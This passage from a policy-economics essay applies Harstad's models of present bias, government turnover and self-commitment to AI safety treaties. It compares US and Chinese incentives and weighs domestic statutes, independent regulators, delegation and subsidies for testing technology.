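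If timelines are short, duties that begin after the next election may come too late, but a government is less willing to accept duties that begin at once. Suppose each period is a four-year term, β = 0.7 and the discount factor is 0.9 a year. A government would then accept an immediate fixed mandate of up to 49% above business as usual. If each term also had a 50% chance of ending with an AI system that made the treaty irrelevant, the limit would fall to 22%, because the government would still have to meet the mandate itself but would expect to bind fewer successors.

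The same uncertainty weakens compliance, because later punishments matter less. With yearly periods and the same β and discount factor, a government would stop complying if the yearly chance of a decisive system arriving exceeded about 35%.

These calculations assume that a single AI system determines the whole outcome. If AI's effects build up gradually, governments will still need testing institutes and regulators long after the first general systems arrive. Even within one term, ministers who keep procrastinating on a safety budget could benefit from committing to it a year ahead.

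### Leaders who rarely change

The United States may gain far more from self-commitment than China. In the turnover formula, if Δ/b is 0.6, an American party with an even chance of keeping office has a β of 0.7, while a Chinese leadership that is 95% sure of staying has a β of 0.97. The commitment gain scales with the square of 1 − β, so the American government would gain a hundred times as much.

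But present bias also has sources other than turnover. Chinese officials can put off unpleasant decisions like anyone else, and disagreement within a leadership about how much the future matters would also produce a bias. The leaders may change even if the party doesn't. Suppose these other sources multiply β by 0.85 in both countries. Then β falls to about 0.60 in the United States and 0.82 in China, and the American gain is only about five times as large as the Chinese gain.

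This difference matters for compliance. In the two-country example, where both governments had the same bias, they complied only if β was between about 0.26 and 0.85, a range that barely includes 0.82 and excludes 0.97. These values are only illustrative, so it would be unwise to rely on Chinese present bias to sustain a treaty. It would be safer to rely on verification good enough to make a response likely.

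A strong wish to bind successors doesn't make the United States a reliable partner either. Harstad cites Paola Conconi and Nicolas Sahuguet (2009), who suggest that leaders may break agreements in an election year, when the consequences will appear only after the vote. Term limits can also shorten leaders' time horizons and make cooperation harder to sustain.

Pressure from companies may give both governments another reason to commit. In Harstad's analysis of lobbying, a few large firms that bear the cost of a policy organize more easily than the many people who benefit from it. Frontier AI has few developers and very many potential victims, and a treaty could help a government resist pressure to relax its rules. This reason doesn't depend on elections, although firms surely exert pressure differently in the two countries.

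### What a government can do at home instead

A government that can bind its successors through domestic measures does not need a treaty for that purpose, so the self-commitment argument depends on how well those measures work. They work best against harms that a country can reduce by itself. For example, a statute requiring hospitals to test AI systems could largely replace a treaty on the subject if later legislatures did not repeal or weaken it.

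Statutes give weaker protection against irreversible steps. Harstad describes a similar problem with natural resources. People who want to conserve a forest must win the political argument every year, because losing once is enough for it to be cut down. Similarly, a government that let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could not take them back. A treaty would support a statute, because a later government would have to leave the treaty as well as change the law.

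An independent regulator can last longer than a minister's promise, especially if its directors serve terms that span elections. Funding it through a fee on developers that the governing party couldn't spend on anything else would remove much of the bias that comes from turnover. But the legislature could still abolish the regulator or redirect the fee.

Governments could also delegate decisions to a shared international agency. Harstad cites a model by Carsten Hefeker and Michael Neugart (2023) in which domestic parties agree that delegation is better than negotiating policies between governments if they have nearly equal chances of winning the next election. Delegation might suit a treaty that leaves technical thresholds to experts, since uncertainty about costs makes a fixed threshold unattractive.

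Another option is to make safety cheaper. Harstad (2020) shows in *Technology and Time Inconsistency* that a government can influence its successors by investing in technology that makes them want to act.

To apply this to AI, suppose that testing effort a brings a benefit of a and costs a²/(2k), where k measures the quality of the available testing tools. With β = 0.7 and no ordinary impatience, the successor chooses an effort of 0.7k. Raising k by one unit saves the successor 0.245 on the testing it would have done anyway. It also leads the successor to test more, and today's government thinks the successor tests too little, so the improvement is worth 0.455 to today's government. A private investor who earned only the cost savings would invest too little in better tools. The government could correct this by raising the investor's return by 86%.

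Harstad's 2015 working paper on the same subject recommends taxing "brown" technology because it makes later restraint more expensive. The AI equivalent might be huge data centres that would lose most of their value if governments limited training. The paper also recommends taxing investment in adaptation, because a country that can cope with pollution has less reason to prevent it. Better defences against AI-assisted attacks could similarly make a future government less careful about frontier models, though few people would want to discourage hospitals from defending themselves against such attacks.

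Safety and capability work are harder to separate in AI than clean and dirty technology are in energy. Tools that help researchers understand a model may help them both test it and make it more capable, so a subsidy for these tools could speed up the race it was meant to slow. Governments would do better to subsidize work that adds little capability, such as testing methods and secure ways to shut systems down.

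Harstad's 2020 article finds that the case for these investments is strongest for long-term problems whose harm spreads to others. The self-commitment case for treaties, by contrast, is strongest when most of the benefit stays within the country. Cheaper safety technology may therefore help most with loss of control, where self-commitment adds the fewest members to a treaty. If other countries adopted the technology, their future governments would find safety cheaper too. But the investment must produce results in time to influence a successor government, so very short timelines weaken this option as well.

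A badly designed treaty can discourage investment. An article from the University of Oslo describes how Denmark, which had invested heavily in wind power, faced tougher demands than Poland when EU countries negotiated emission cuts. Countries that expect this treatment invest less, and if the next negotiation is soon, a climate treaty may leave them with less green technology than they would have without one. A five-year AI agreement could likewise discourage investment in testing tools if members expected the next round of talks to place the heaviest duties on whoever could test most cheaply.
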